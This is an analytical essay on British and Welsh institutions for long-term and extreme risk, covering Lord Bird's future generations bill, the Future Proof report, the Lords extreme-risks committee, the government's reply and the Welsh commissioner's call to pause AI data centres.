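No clause of the bill mentions artificial intelligence or existential risk. Clause 16 comes closest. It would require a minister to publish a "futures and forecasting report" within a year of each general election. The report would assess risks over at least the next 25 years, including "high-impact, low-probability risks", global risks and risks that may emerge or grow. Each department would have to explain how it planned to prevent or prepare for them.

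A conscientious minister could have covered AI in that report, but the bill names no source of advice on AI or engineered pathogens equivalent to the official bodies on climate and biodiversity whose advice the minister would have to take into account. The minister would also have to consider the views of people aged 11 to 25. The reports would have been infrequent. After the election of July 2024, one would have been due by July 2025, and the next might not have appeared until the summer of 2030.

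The Commission could demand information from public bodies, which do not include AI companies. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *wellbeing of future generations*, an earlier version of the bill would have made medium-sized and larger companies account for how their activities relate to national wellbeing. The 2021 version dropped that duty. It also exempted changes made for defence or national security from impact assessments, so the government could have put AI into its nuclear early-warning systems without publishing an assessment.

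### The bill in Parliament

Bird introduced the bill in October 2019, shortly before a general election, and again in January 2020. It was a private member's bill, meaning an individual legislator had proposed it without the government's backing. Such bills rarely become law, and in March 2020 the government said it could not support this one as it stood.

The redrafted bill of May 2021 did better, partly because it came first in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get time for debate. Most peers who spoke in June supported it. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former judge, thought the Welsh duties might be too vague to enforce and welcomed the bill's stronger role for courts. Other supporters discussed obesity, social care, children's mental health and collective bargaining.

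Lord Moylan called the bill undemocratic because an independent commission would constrain what people could vote for. He also pointed out that earlier generations had built sewers and railways without one. Lord Flight objected that the biggest shocks, such as COVID-19, always take governments by surprise. If so, clause 16 would be useless against extreme risks, but Lord Bourne gave a good counterexample. A government exercise in 2016 had shown that Britain would not have enough ventilators in a flu pandemic, and ministers did nothing about it. The government had the forecast but no obligation to act on it, a gap that clause 16's departmental plans might have narrowed.

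The Lords passed the bill on 4 February 2022. According to UK Parliament's record, it reached the House of Commons four days later, sponsored there by the Conservative MP Simon Fell. The session ended that spring before the Commons had passed it. Bird reintroduced the bill in July 2022, but it never got a second reading and is no longer before Parliament.

The campaign took up a quarter of the secretariat's time in 2020–21, twice as much as the risk management paper that preceded the government's promised review. By October 2021 Brian and Hilton were advising the group to focus less on the bill and more on smaller changes in the same direction.

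### How much of the existential-risk agenda survived

The group's members had received different advice before Bird wrote his first draft. *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* (2019), a paper written for them, argues that earlier institutions overlooked existential risk from new technology. It recommends an explicit mandate to consider such risks and names AI as one of them. It also notes that Britain's national risk assessment then covered only the next two years, and that no minister was responsible for long-term risks.

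| Subject | Advisory paper, 2019 | Lord Bird's bill, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle | Equal worth of present and future people as the strongest option; Welsh wording sufficient | Sustainable development principle, as in Wales |
| National risk assessment | At least 25 years, including "global existential" threats | At least 25 years, including "global" and "high-impact, low-probability" risks |
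| Guardian's duty on technological risks | Explicit duty to check that Britain considers them | None |
| Expertise | Multidisciplinary team with links to academics | No required expertise; a citizens' panel of at least 50 |
| Wellbeing goals | Optional | Central |
| Enforcement | Powers no greater, or not much greater, than in Wales | Court orders and fines |

The bill kept the 25-year risk assessment, which would have been a real improvement on two years, but dropped the duty that would have made someone responsible for existential risk. It also gained the kind of strong enforcement that the paper had warned against because the most powerful institutions abroad had not lasted. The bill would therefore have created a body strong enough to make enemies without explicitly instructing it to look at the dangers the group cared about most.

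In an online post, *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, Larks and Myers (2022) criticised the bill for not using the words "existential risks". Hilton replied that the omission was deliberate. CSER staff had advised him to write "global risks" because they thought it better to avoid the "existential risks" brand. He considered the section on risks his biggest contribution to the draft.

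The softer phrase might have reassured legislators who found talk of extinction eccentric, and it was broad enough to cover AI. But a government could also have satisfied it with a chapter on floods and influenza. Since Hilton did not expect this draft to become law, being explicit would have risked little. A campaign bill matters mainly for the ideas it gives politicians. At least one MP did take the point. The secretariat had drafted some words for Wera Hobhouse, a vice-chair of the group, who told the Commons in May 2021 that such a bill would help the country plan for pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "risks from future technologies".

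Larks and Myers also feared that vague duties would help people block useful infrastructure, and that extra paperwork could slow emergency purchases and so make a catastrophe more likely. Hilton thought the second danger was very small, because a public body could skip an impact assessment by publishing its reasons. He agreed that the bill had too many overseers, and he would have removed the role for courts. He explained that Bird's team had included as many ideas as possible because politicians like to support a bill that contains one of their own.

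Hilton and John Myers disagreed mainly about whether governments should do more long-term planning of every kind. Hilton thought governments would plan better if the law required them to set and track long-term goals. Myers replied that British governments had often planned badly for the long term, for example by spending decades trying to move jobs away from the most productive regions. Hilton answered with a list of successes, including flood defence, cyber security and nuclear decommissioning. These examples don't settle the question, since each man picked his own. Myers suggested a fairer test, in which randomly chosen mayors would take on the new duties and researchers would compare them with the rest.

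The two sides were closer on AI. Larks and Myers argued that the right institutions for AI might differ greatly from those for pandemics, and that people whose main aim is to reduce existential risk should design a body for that purpose. Hilton agreed that different sectors may need different approaches. In his later review, he concluded that work on specific risks to future generations might have achieved more than the group's attempts to make government as a whole think further ahead.

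## The Future Proof report and the British government's management of extreme risk

While Lord Bird was asking Parliament for a commission to protect future generations, some of the same people were trying to change how British civil servants handle the worst risks. They set out their plan in *Future Proof*, which Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther published in June 2021. Ord was a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Mercer and Dannreuther ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and both had worked in or for government. Sam Hilton, from the parliamentary group's secretariat, contributed the section on risk management.

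Future Proof argued that Covid had given ministers a short time to act on extreme risks before the public's interest faded, and that tens of millions of pounds would achieve a lot. The pandemic had cost the government over £300 billion in 2020 alone. Before it arrived, the public version of Britain's risk assessment had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people, and the official plan for a flu pandemic had not considered a lockdown. The report concentrated on AI and biological threats because Ord and his colleagues thought climate change and nuclear weapons already got more attention from policymakers.

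### The AI recommendations

Ord (2021) costed several of the AI proposals post by post in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, a working paper behind the report.

| Recommendation | Annual cost in *Future Proof* | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI progress and its effects on society | £600,000 | Six full-time experts |
| Bring technical experts into government | £1.5 million | About 16 specialist posts and two people to run the scheme |
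| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their working lives | £200,000 | Two officials looking for weaknesses |
| Provide free computing for AI safety and socially useful research | £35 million | Time on large clusters of specialised chips |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | None given | A policy commitment |

The tracking team would have followed where AI researchers were moving, who had access to computing power and how AI was affecting the risk of a global catastrophe. The scheme for experts copied TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists in Congress.

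The computing fund accounts for about two-thirds of the annual costs in the report, which total roughly £53 million. Universities could not afford the computing behind the largest models, and Ord and colleagues thought this had skewed research towards short-term aims. With public computing, academics could scrutinise commercial models and work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

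The nuclear recommendation cost nothing, but the Ministry of Defence would first have to work out how Britain could make a commitment that other countries would believe. Ord and colleagues also wanted Britain to rule out cyber operations, including spying, against the nuclear command systems of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An intruder's software might be mistaken for the start of an attack or cause a fault at a critical moment.

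These early proposals were cheap, but none would have given the government power over a company developing a dangerous model. That gap looked less serious in 2021. The report cites a survey in which the median scientist expected AI to reach human-level intelligence in 2040.

Ord's proposed AI risk unit was also small. It would have three officials, paid about £52,000 to £59,000, and two of them would mainly coordinate with other parts of government. Such salaries were already a problem for the government, which admitted in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) that competition from private employers made it hard to recruit data and technology specialists for its new crisis centre.

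### The three lines of defence

The £8.3 million risk-management package was the report's main proposal for reforming government itself. It borrowed the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and other companies use to separate the people who manage a risk from the people who check on them. Ord adapted it as follows:

1. Departments own the risks. Eight new Risk Ownership Units, each with two to six civil servants, would manage extreme risks from day to day. They would cover AI, biological security and the electricity grid, among other subjects, and ministers would answer for the risks in their departments.
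2. A Chief Risk Officer oversees the owners. This senior official, with a staff of ten, would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response.
3. A National Extreme Risks Institute audits the whole system. It would have 13 staff, legal independence from the government and, ideally, an endowment that no chancellor could cut.

Suppose tests show that a new AI model can give a novice useful help in making a dangerous virus. The AI unit in the business department and the biological unit in the health department might each regard this as the other's problem. The Chief Risk Officer would make one minister responsible and demand a plan. The institute would then test the plan, perhaps by asking experts to attack it as a terrorist would, and publish its criticisms where it safely could. But if the plan required the company to withhold its model, the minister would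 still need a law that allowed the government to enforce this.

The model is meant to fix a failure of accountability. Ord and colleagues argue that without a Chief Risk Officer, nobody has overall responsibility, and government neglects rare disasters to deal with urgent business. They also argue that people outside the system need an independent auditor to tell whether the officer is doing the job properly. They considered giving the audit to the National Audit Office, which would be simpler, but it would lack expertise in extreme risks. The institute they proposed would have had only one AI expert, so it too would have depended heavily on outsiders.

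The three lines together would employ 48 people and cost £4.12 million a year. The other £4.14 million would pay for first projects, including the AI tracking team, the specialist posts and the stress-testing. *Future Proof* also lists those projects separately, so anyone who adds up its costs counts them twice. The figures for a proposed regulator of military software differ even more, at £538,000 a year in Ord's paper and £5 million in *Future Proof*. These discrepancies would matter in a budget but hardly affect the comparison with the cost of Covid.

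*Three lines of defence*, Ord's evidence to a House of Lords committee, set out an earlier version that put a different official in charge, a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks. The post would have been part of the existing security system, where officials are used to preparing for things that may never happen. Ord also reported that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that around 20 experts were interested in working in the new bodies. This support made the plan easier to start, but it would have needed safeguards, because a small community of researchers and donors would have helped to design, fund and staff the organisation that audited the government on their own subject.

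### A discount rate instead of a commissioner

Future Proof's summary roadmap recommends a Chief Risk Officer, a revised discount rate and Treasury action on intergenerational fairness. Neither the roadmap nor the full text proposes a commissioner for people not yet born. The report's closest proposal is a legal requirement for each new government to confirm a long-term strategy, including its plans for extreme risks. A designated minister and a select committee would oversee progress.

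The plan accounts for future people mainly through the Treasury. Ord wanted the Treasury to publish long-term trends and forecasts, assess how policies affect different generations, and adopt a fiscal rule covering everything the government owns and owes. He took these ideas from an earlier Lords committee on intergenerational fairness. They resemble John and MacAskill's posterity impact assessments, except that the Treasury would carry them out without an independent guardian checking its work.

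Leaving out a commissioner made political sense because the report could justify its plan by the benefits to living voters alone. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and of one caused by unaligned AI at one in ten. He told the Lords that these were rough personal estimates and that other experts would differ, but the plan could be justified even if the risk were far lower. If the state values a life at £2 million, the lives of Britain's roughly 67 million people are worth about £134 trillion. Spending £8.3 million a year would then pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of everyone in Britain dying by one in 16 million. But the same calculation would justify nearly any inexpensive proposal, and it doesn't show whether 48 officials would reduce the risk at all.

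The discount rate matters more for harms further away. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging policies and projects, converts future costs and benefits into today's money by shrinking them a little for each year of delay. The rate starts at 3.5% a year and has three parts:

- 0.5 points for pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later
- 1 point for the chance that some catastrophe or upheaval will wipe out the benefits
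- 2 points for economic growth, because an extra pound does less for people who are richer

Suppose officials are considering a £60 million programme that is certain to prevent £1 billion of damage in exactly 100 years. The Treasury's rate falls to 3% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75, so the damage is worth this much today:

£1 billion ÷ (1.035<sup>30</sup> × 1.03<sup>45</sup> × 1.025<sup>25</sup>) ≈ £51 million

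The programme costs more than it saves, so it fails. Ord and colleagues wanted to set pure time preference at zero, which would take roughly half a percentage point off each rate. The value of the damage would then rise to about £83 million, and the programme would pass. They also wanted the rate to decline faster in the long run, which would raise the value further.

They had another objection, which applies particularly to extreme risks. The growth part of the rate assumes people will be richer in future, but a disaster could make them much poorer. An extra pound would then be worth more to them than to us, and discounting it for growth would be a mistake. The allowance for catastrophe is awkward too, because the more dangerous officials think the future is, the higher the discount rate and the less they will pay to make it safer.

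For AI, though, discounting may be a minor problem. If the £1 billion of damage came in ten years rather than 100, it would be worth £709 million at 3.5% and £744 million at 3%. At either rate, a Treasury official who expects dangerous AI within a decade has reason to spend money on preventing it, and the half-point difference will not persuade one who doubts the danger exists.

### The Lords committee's version

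Six months after *Future Proof*, a House of Lords select committee endorsed a version of that report's main reform in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The committee drew on 85 witnesses and 99 written submissions, and its evidence covered AI, among other subjects. Its members also saw a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential ranking of dangers to the country.

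*Future Proof* criticised the government's risk assessment because its two-year outlook made rare disasters seem negligible and overlooked slow-moving ones. The process was also too secretive for outsiders to correct. Nobody formally audited whether departments had prepared for the risks assigned to them. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that coordinated emergency planning, could encourage departments to prepare but could not compel them. Its director described the approach as "carrot rather than stick".

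The House of Lords committee therefore recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any ministry and under a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set standards, audit departments against them every year and commission research. The committee considered a dedicated minister instead, but found Sir Oliver Letwin's objection persuasive. Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, said that such a minister would never have the rank to make a chancellor spend money on something that was not happening.

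This differs from Ord's model, in which a Chief Risk Officer would oversee departments and a separate institute would audit the whole system. The Lords committee proposed giving both jobs to one office, which would be easier to set up. A standing council of expert advisers would challenge and guide the office, but no separate institute would audit it. In a later briefing for ministers, CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the separation of oversight and audit fundamental.

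The 2019 accident at Toddbrook Reservoir shows why an auditor has to look beyond compliance. Part of the dam's spillway collapsed although the reservoir had complied fully with the law, and 1,500 people had to leave their homes. The engineer who led the independent review told the committee that the spillway should have coped with a flood expected once in 10,000 years, but it failed in one expected slightly more often than once in 100 years. An auditor of AI risk could likewise miss a danger by confirming that a department had a plan without checking whether it would work.

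The committee also wanted changes to the risk assessment itself:

- a five-year outlook, with a longer look at 15 years for slow, unlikely or especially serious risks
- more frequent reviews of risks that change quickly
- a measure of how vulnerable the country is, as well as how likely and how damaging each event would be
- several scenarios for a risk that could unfold in different ways
- an annual debate in each house of Parliament, and a new joint committee to examine the government's plans

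These would have helped with AI, but the committee's general approach suits it less well. Its definition of an extreme risk covers national and regional disasters as well as global ones, so floods and power cuts can qualify. It also concluded that the best response to unpredictable dangers is "generalised resilience", the ability to cope with and recover from many kinds of shock. Stockpiles, trained volunteers and clear lines of communication help in a flood or a pandemic, but not with an existential catastrophe, which allows no recovery. The committee did call for more prevention, citing research that found reducing disaster risk saves about four times what it costs. But an office could score well on general resilience and still have no plan to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable AI system.

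### The government's reply

The government replied in March 2022. According to the Cabinet Office, it accepted many of the recommendations and refused only two outright. On the proposal for a Chief Risk Officer, ministers agreed with the principle of stronger accountability and promised to consider the idea further once they had the results of an internal review of crisis capabilities and of the public inquiry into Covid.

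Their one substantive reason for caution was that a new office might weaken the accountability of the people who manage risks. A health minister, for example, might pay less attention to pandemics if another official seemed to be in charge of them. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) responds that, under the designs proposed by the Lords and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, departments would keep ultimate responsibility and the Chief Risk Officer would manage no risks. The objection applies more strongly to *Future Proof*, which gave its Chief Risk Officer overall responsibility for risk management across government.

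The reply was more definite about smaller changes. The government had already set up a new ministerial sub-committee to oversee resilience, replacing one that had stopped meeting in 2019. It promised training for ministers and officials, a new biological security strategy and a study of how long-term trends might create new risks or worsen existing ones. It agreed with the principle of investing in resilience but did not commit to a spending target. Its answer to the spending recommendation did not mention the discount rate, although the Lords had blamed the Green Book for discouraging spending on prevention.

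### What changed after 2022

By January 2023 the government had reorganised the Cabinet Office instead of creating an independent body. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the minister described a new resilience directorate for planning ahead and a new unit supporting COBRA, the government's emergency committee. Separating them was sensible because officials who handle both planning and emergencies tend to neglect planning during a crisis. But both teams worked for ministers, so neither could audit the government independently.

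The Resilience Framework of December 2022 had also created a Head of Resilience, who sets standards and spreads good practice. The post is the nearest equivalent to a Chief Risk Officer, but it has no power to assign risks to ministers. Meanwhile, the Treasury was appointing a head of the risk profession to improve the skills of officials who manage risk.

Ministers had said they would wait for the Covid inquiry's findings. In July 2024 the inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. A year later the government published its Resilience Action Plan, which kept responsibility with departments and the Cabinet Office. The Chronic Risks Analysis published with it assessed slow-moving dangers separately, roughly as the Lords had asked, and included AI among them. But AI also fits the Lords' description of a risk that changes quickly and needs more frequent review.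 The separate process is an improvement only if officials revise the AI entry much more often than the entry on an ageing population.

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial committee on resilience (Lords) | New sub-committee of the National Security Council | Adopted |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council (*Future Proof*) | Included in the 2023 Biological Security Strategy | Adopted |
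| Longer outlook for the national risk assessment (both) | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for deliberate attacks; separate analysis of chronic risks | Adopted in another form |
| Chief Risk Officer (both) | Head of Resilience with weaker powers | Adopted in another form |
| AI experts and progress tracking (*Future Proof*) | A specialist body, now the UK AI Security Institute | Adopted in another form |
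| Public computing for AI research (*Future Proof*) | National supercomputers open to researchers | Adopted in another form |
| No AI in nuclear command (*Future Proof*) | A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human political control | Adopted in another form |
| Independent auditor of preparedness (both) | No such body | Not adopted |
| Lower discount rate (*Future Proof*) | Standard rate still 3.5% | Not adopted |
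| Legal duty to confirm a long-term strategy (*Future Proof*) | No such law | Not adopted |

In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised that a human politician would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise does not exclude AI from the systems that inform the decision, so a false alarm from an AI system could still lead that politician to order a launch.

The government rarely refused recommendations outright. The clearest refusal came before *Future Proof* was published, when the government declined to create a national biosecurity centre that a parliamentary committee had recommended. Ord and colleagues repeated the recommendation, but said the new UK Health Security Agency could do the job if it covered deliberate and accidental outbreaks as well as natural ones. More often, ministers agreed with an idea in principle and then adopted a milder measure. At the start of 2026,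 Britain had no Chief Risk Officer and no independent auditor for extreme risks, which fits Hilton's judgment that its progress had been real but incremental.

### How much was due to Future Proof

The advocates could point to some encouraging signs. CSER quotes Penny Mordaunt, then the minister responsible for resilience, who wrote in July 2021 that the government needed to follow the work of organisations like Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on AI and other threats. Two months later, the National AI Strategy said the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. The briefing also says officials were already exploring the three lines of defence across Whitehall.

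Mordaunt's remark is the best of this evidence because it names the institute where Ord worked and appeared in an official consultation a month after his report. It shows that the minister knew of the institute's work, but not that she changed a policy because of it. The strategy's sentence on AI shows that the government was aware of the concern, but doesn't identify who raised it. The claim about Whitehall comes from people who were still lobbying for the model.

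*Future Proof* also has a direct link to the Lords committee. Ord submitted his plan to the committee, and the committee's report quotes Cassidy Nelson, who contributed to *Future Proof*'s biosecurity section, on how quickly the technology for engineering biological weapons was advancing. Two of the committee's 12 members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had endorsed *Future Proof* in its opening pages. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister credited Rees with originating the committee's report.

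Even so, the idea of a powerful risk office had other sources. In explaining why it wanted one, the House of Lords committee cites Letwin, the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter and the chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, among others, but not Ord. The Public Accounts Committee made a similar recommendation after a report by the National Audit Office. The Cabinet Office said it had identified many of the improvements through its own reviews. The government announced its review of the national risk assessment, and its interest in unlikely but catastrophic threats, in March 2021, before *Future Proof* came out.

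The report's influence on public discussion is therefore easier to show than its influence on government action. Ord and colleagues helped bring extreme risks and the idea of a Chief Risk Officer to a receptive committee. Their specific contribution was to insist on an auditor who did not answer to ministers, which the government never accepted.

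## The Welsh commissioner and AI

Lord Bird copied his bill from a Welsh law whose duties came into force in 2016. The law created an independent Future Generations Commissioner, who checks on ministers and councils. The role resembles the outside auditor Toby Ord wanted for government departments, but the commissioner has no special responsibility for disasters. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, included AI in his strategy, and in November 2026 he called for a pause on new AI data centres in Wales.

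### What the Act requires

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 legally requires public bodies, including Welsh ministers, councils and health boards, to follow the sustainable development principle as they improve the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), the Act applies to 55 public bodies, 12 Public Services Boards (local partnerships between such bodies) and many town and community councils.

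Each body sets its own objectives, which have to contribute to seven national goals. The goals describe a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. Bodies also have to follow five "ways of working", which amount to a checklist for decisions. Suppose a council wants to buy an AI system that decides which families its social workers visit first. The Act would expect the council to:

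- consider how the system might affect families and staff years from now (long-term)
- ask whether it would stop problems from arising or getting worse (prevention)
- check that it does not undermine other goals, for example by working badly in Welsh (integration)
- plan it with the health board and other services (collaboration)
- ask the families what they think (involvement)

If the council skipped these steps, the commissioner could offer advice or criticise its progress towards its objectives. He could also open a formal review under section 20 of the Act and recommend changes. The council would then have to take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, unless it had a good reason to refuse or chose another way to address the problem. He could not fine the council or cancel the purchase.

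By July 2026, public bodies had adopted 22% of the 50 recommendations in Walker's main report of 2025 and accepted another 30%, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can: The Long View* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh Government. But the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* quotes the public auditor's finding that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and the auditor singled out the health system. So the Act's influence is uneven even on subjects that Welsh public bodies know well and control.

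### How AI entered the office's work

The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales first treated AI mainly as a threat to jobs. On an old website, it explained why the role existed partly by asking what would happen to people's grandchildren if robots, AI and computers eliminated around 35% of British jobs. The office also published blog posts on whether robots should speak Welsh, a reasonable concern because Wales has a legal goal of keeping its language alive.

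Walker took office in 2023 and set out a strategy called Cymru Can ("Wales can"), which runs to 2030. AI falls under the "well-being economy" mission, one of the strategy's five. An online summary, *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales – Cymru Can* (2024), states that AI might improve healthcare, transport and education, but that Wales has to adopt it in a way that supports human rights and fairness. Almost one in five people in Wales lacked basic digital skills, the highest share of any UK region. People over 75 were the most likely to be cut off from digital services, while automation was a bigger threat to women and young people.

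These are real problems, and Welsh public bodies can do something about them by training people or keeping a telephone line open for those who can't use an app. They are also problems of distribution, in which AI works roughly as intended but some people lose out.

AI then moved slightly up the office's agenda. In the foreword to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), Walker urged Wales to reverse nature loss, cut carbon emissions, reduce poverty and fix its food system, among other aims. His 2026 briefing lists five early results of that report, none of which concerns AI. They cover fair pay, the design of local places, preventive spending, food supplies and climate risk.

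The annual report of July 2026 includes a three-page chapter called "AI & the Future", which it labels a critical focus. The food chapter is five pages long. The commissioner's web summary of the report, *A Year of Impact, Powering Change*, shows more practical results for food than for AI. Walker could point to a promised national food strategy and a scheme for Welsh vegetables in schools that had grown from six council areas to 18, while the summary does not mention AI. *New Welsh Government urged to focus on long-term action over quick wins* (Gregory, 2026) reports that when Walker urged the new government in May to prepare for future crises, he named food, energy, nature and public health.

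Neither that web summary nor the July briefing mentions people losing control of AI or using it to cause a catastrophe. *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), the Welsh commissioner's paper on how the Welsh Parliament (the Senedd) could think further ahead, does not mention these risks either. It refers to AI only once, in a line about parliaments in Chile, Uruguay and Kenya that have used foresight to explore the technology's effects.

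The annual report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050, who thanks today's leaders for clean air and for a country where people have enough to live well. Imagining her makes future people feel real, but it also assumes that somebody will be alive in 2050, which an existential risk puts in doubt.

### The call to pause data centres

Walker's most direct intervention on AI was about data centres. Stephen Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reports that Walker wanted Wales to stop approving new ones until it had national guidance and safeguards. Walker also wanted planning decisions to comply with the Act.

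*Data centres in Wales* (Woodgate, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd's research service, explains that Welsh planning policy does not mention data centres, although the English and Scottish frameworks do. Councils therefore have to judge each application against general policies and their own local plans.

The industry is also growing quickly. Engineers usually measure a data centre's capacity by the electrical power available to its computers. Wales had 154 megawatts in 2024, the most in Great Britain outside London. Woodgate lists proposed sites of 150 megawatts in Cardiff, 200 in Newport and 349 on Anglesey. A campus in Bridgend would have about four times the capacity of an existing 148-megawatt site, or nearly 600 megawatts. The four would add about 1,290 megawatts, more than eight times what Wales had in 2024.

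That growth supports the argument of CPRW, a Welsh countryside charity that backed Walker in early December. *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) reports that CPRW wants a pause until someone has assessed the centres' collective effect on the environment. A council deciding on one site is badly placed to judge whether Wales has enough water and grid capacity for all of them. Friends of the Earth's *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* (2026), a petition already online in October, asks for a plan showing how many centres the country can support while meeting its climate and nature targets.

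The national policy Walker asked for might make data centres easier to approve, however. It could require councils to give weight to the need for computing power, which they don't have to do now.

#### Legal force and the governments' positions

Walker's call has no legal force. Developers can keep submitting applications and councils can keep approving them unless Welsh ministers change the rules or intervene. He could strengthen his case with a section 20 review of how ministers or councils handle data centres, but the review would still end in recommendations.

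The commissioner's recommendations sometimes work. His predecessor, Sophie Howe, opposed a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport, arguing at the public inquiry that it would contradict the government's sustainability policies. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, later abandoned the road. But Shipton (2025), in *Is the push for economic growth creating tension*, reports that he did so for reasons of cost as well as the environment, so Howe may only have strengthened a case that ministers already found persuasive.

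Ministers have stronger reasons to disagree on data centres. Adam Price, the Welsh minister for enterprise, connectivity and energy, told the Senedd before Walker's call that Wales should not merely host this infrastructure and that "we want to get the benefit of it". His position leaves room for tougher conditions but is hard to reconcile with refusing new sites. The previous Welsh Government had argued that data centres would bring electricity grid improvements that Wales might otherwise wait many years for. When a member of the Senedd asked about water in January 2026, ministers pointed to a new advisory group on AI and to talks with operators about cooling (Senedd, *WQ98006*, 2026).

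The British government had already rejected a similar idea. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a Labour MP that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" on approving data centres. He understood people's concerns but thought the centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*).

Walker's call for a pause on new approvals also came too late to affect some of the largest projects. Bridgend's planners had already accepted the biggest campus, and Cardiff Council had approved another site in March.

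### What runs inside the building

A pause would govern the land, water and electricity that AI uses. It would affect AI itself only indirectly, by making computing power a little scarcer.

Two identical data centres outside Newport could use the same amount of water and make the same noise, while one stores hospital records and the other trains a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. A planning officer would have little reason to treat them differently, because councils have to decide applications on planning grounds. The environmental assessment that most large sites need would cover the effect on local wildlife, but not what the model could do after training.

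AI data centres could be hard to tell apart from other data centres. Woodgate notes that data centres have no accepted formal definition, and that their services fall into two broad categories, AI and cloud computing. If Wales paused only "AI data centres", a developer could describe its building as a cloud facility and later rent the computers to an AI company. Pausing all data centres would close that loophole, but would also stop buildings meant for email and medical records.

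A company turned away by Wales could also train its model elsewhere. Training makes up most of the computing work in AI data centres, and it does not need to happen near users, as some services do to avoid delay. A Welsh pause would matter more for extreme risk if many other governments followed, since a worldwide shortage of computing power would slow the most expensive training, though it would slow safe and dangerous models alike.

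Rules aimed at extreme risk would have to cover the computing used for AI. For example, a government could require data-centre operators to report any customer using more than a set amount of computing power, and to shut down a training run if tests found a serious danger. Wales is poorly placed to introduce such rules first, because the UK government and Parliament hold most of the relevant powers.

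### Who can decide what

The Senedd controls planning, the environment and much of economic policy. Westminster keeps energy, national security, cyber security and telecommunications. It also keeps product safety, so Wales probably could not make a company test a model before putting it on sale. The table shows how Wales and Westminster divide the decisions about a single data centre and the model inside it.

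| Decision | Who makes it | What the commissioner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Usually the local council | Advise, review and recommend |
| National planning policy | Welsh ministers | Advise, review and recommend |
| Pollution permits | Natural Resources Wales, the environmental regulator | Advise, review and recommend |
| Priority access to the electricity grid | UK Government | Argue in public |
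| National security and cyber security rules | UK Government | Argue in public |
| Training or releasing a model | The company, within UK law | Offer advice |

The rows overlap in practice. Two of the UK Government's AI Growth Zones, where it offers data centres quicker access to power and help with planning, are in Wales. The UK Government also classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, alongside water and the emergency services. Cardiff Council's planning reports cited that status when the council approved the site in March, so the UK Government's decision influenced one that was formally the council's to make.

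The commissioner can influence private companies only by persuasion. The Act lets him advise any person he thinks is taking steps, or wants to take steps, towards the national goals. An AI developer could accept that advice, but it has no duty to respond. Even regulators struggle to get information from the industry. Woodgate quotes the Environment Agency, which covers England, on the barriers it met in trying to find out how much water data centres use. A commissioner with no authority over the operators therefore has little chance of learning which models they run.

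Walker has more influence over how Wales uses AI than over how companies build it. The Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales integrated impact assessment* accepts that every decision to develop or adopt AI must consider future generations. It connects the plan to the seven goals through economic opportunity, digital skills, services designed around their users and the Welsh language. Walker could hold ministers to that commitment if they bought an unreliable system for hospitals. But losing Welsh hospitals as customers would not make companies stop building frontier models, because they have many others.

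### Could the Act cover extinction?

The Act's wording would probably not stop a commissioner who wanted to work on existential risk. His legal duty is to "act as a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs", according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Meet the Commissioner*. A sensible court would try to avoid reading this duty as excluding extinction, though a sceptic could argue that people who never exist have no needs. On the sceptic's reading, the commissioner would absurdly have to guard against a disaster that left a thousand hungry survivors but not one that killed everyone.

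The principle also protects the needs of the present, which offers another way around the problem. An AI system that killed everyone would fail to meet those needs. A lasting dystopia fits the wording even more easily, because people would be alive but unable to get what they need.

Under the principle, public bodies must *seek* to protect these interests, so the duty applies when they make a decision. A body that took a reckless gamble could break its duty even if no harm resulted. This is an advantage over Tyler John's scheme of rewarding officials decades later, which works only if someone survives to judge them.

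Suppose Public Health Wales planned to publish detailed data on dangerous pathogens, and scientists warned that an AI model trained on the data could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. The commissioner could advise against publication, or review how the agency had weighed the long-term risk. He could do either under his existing powers, because a Welsh public body would be making the decision.

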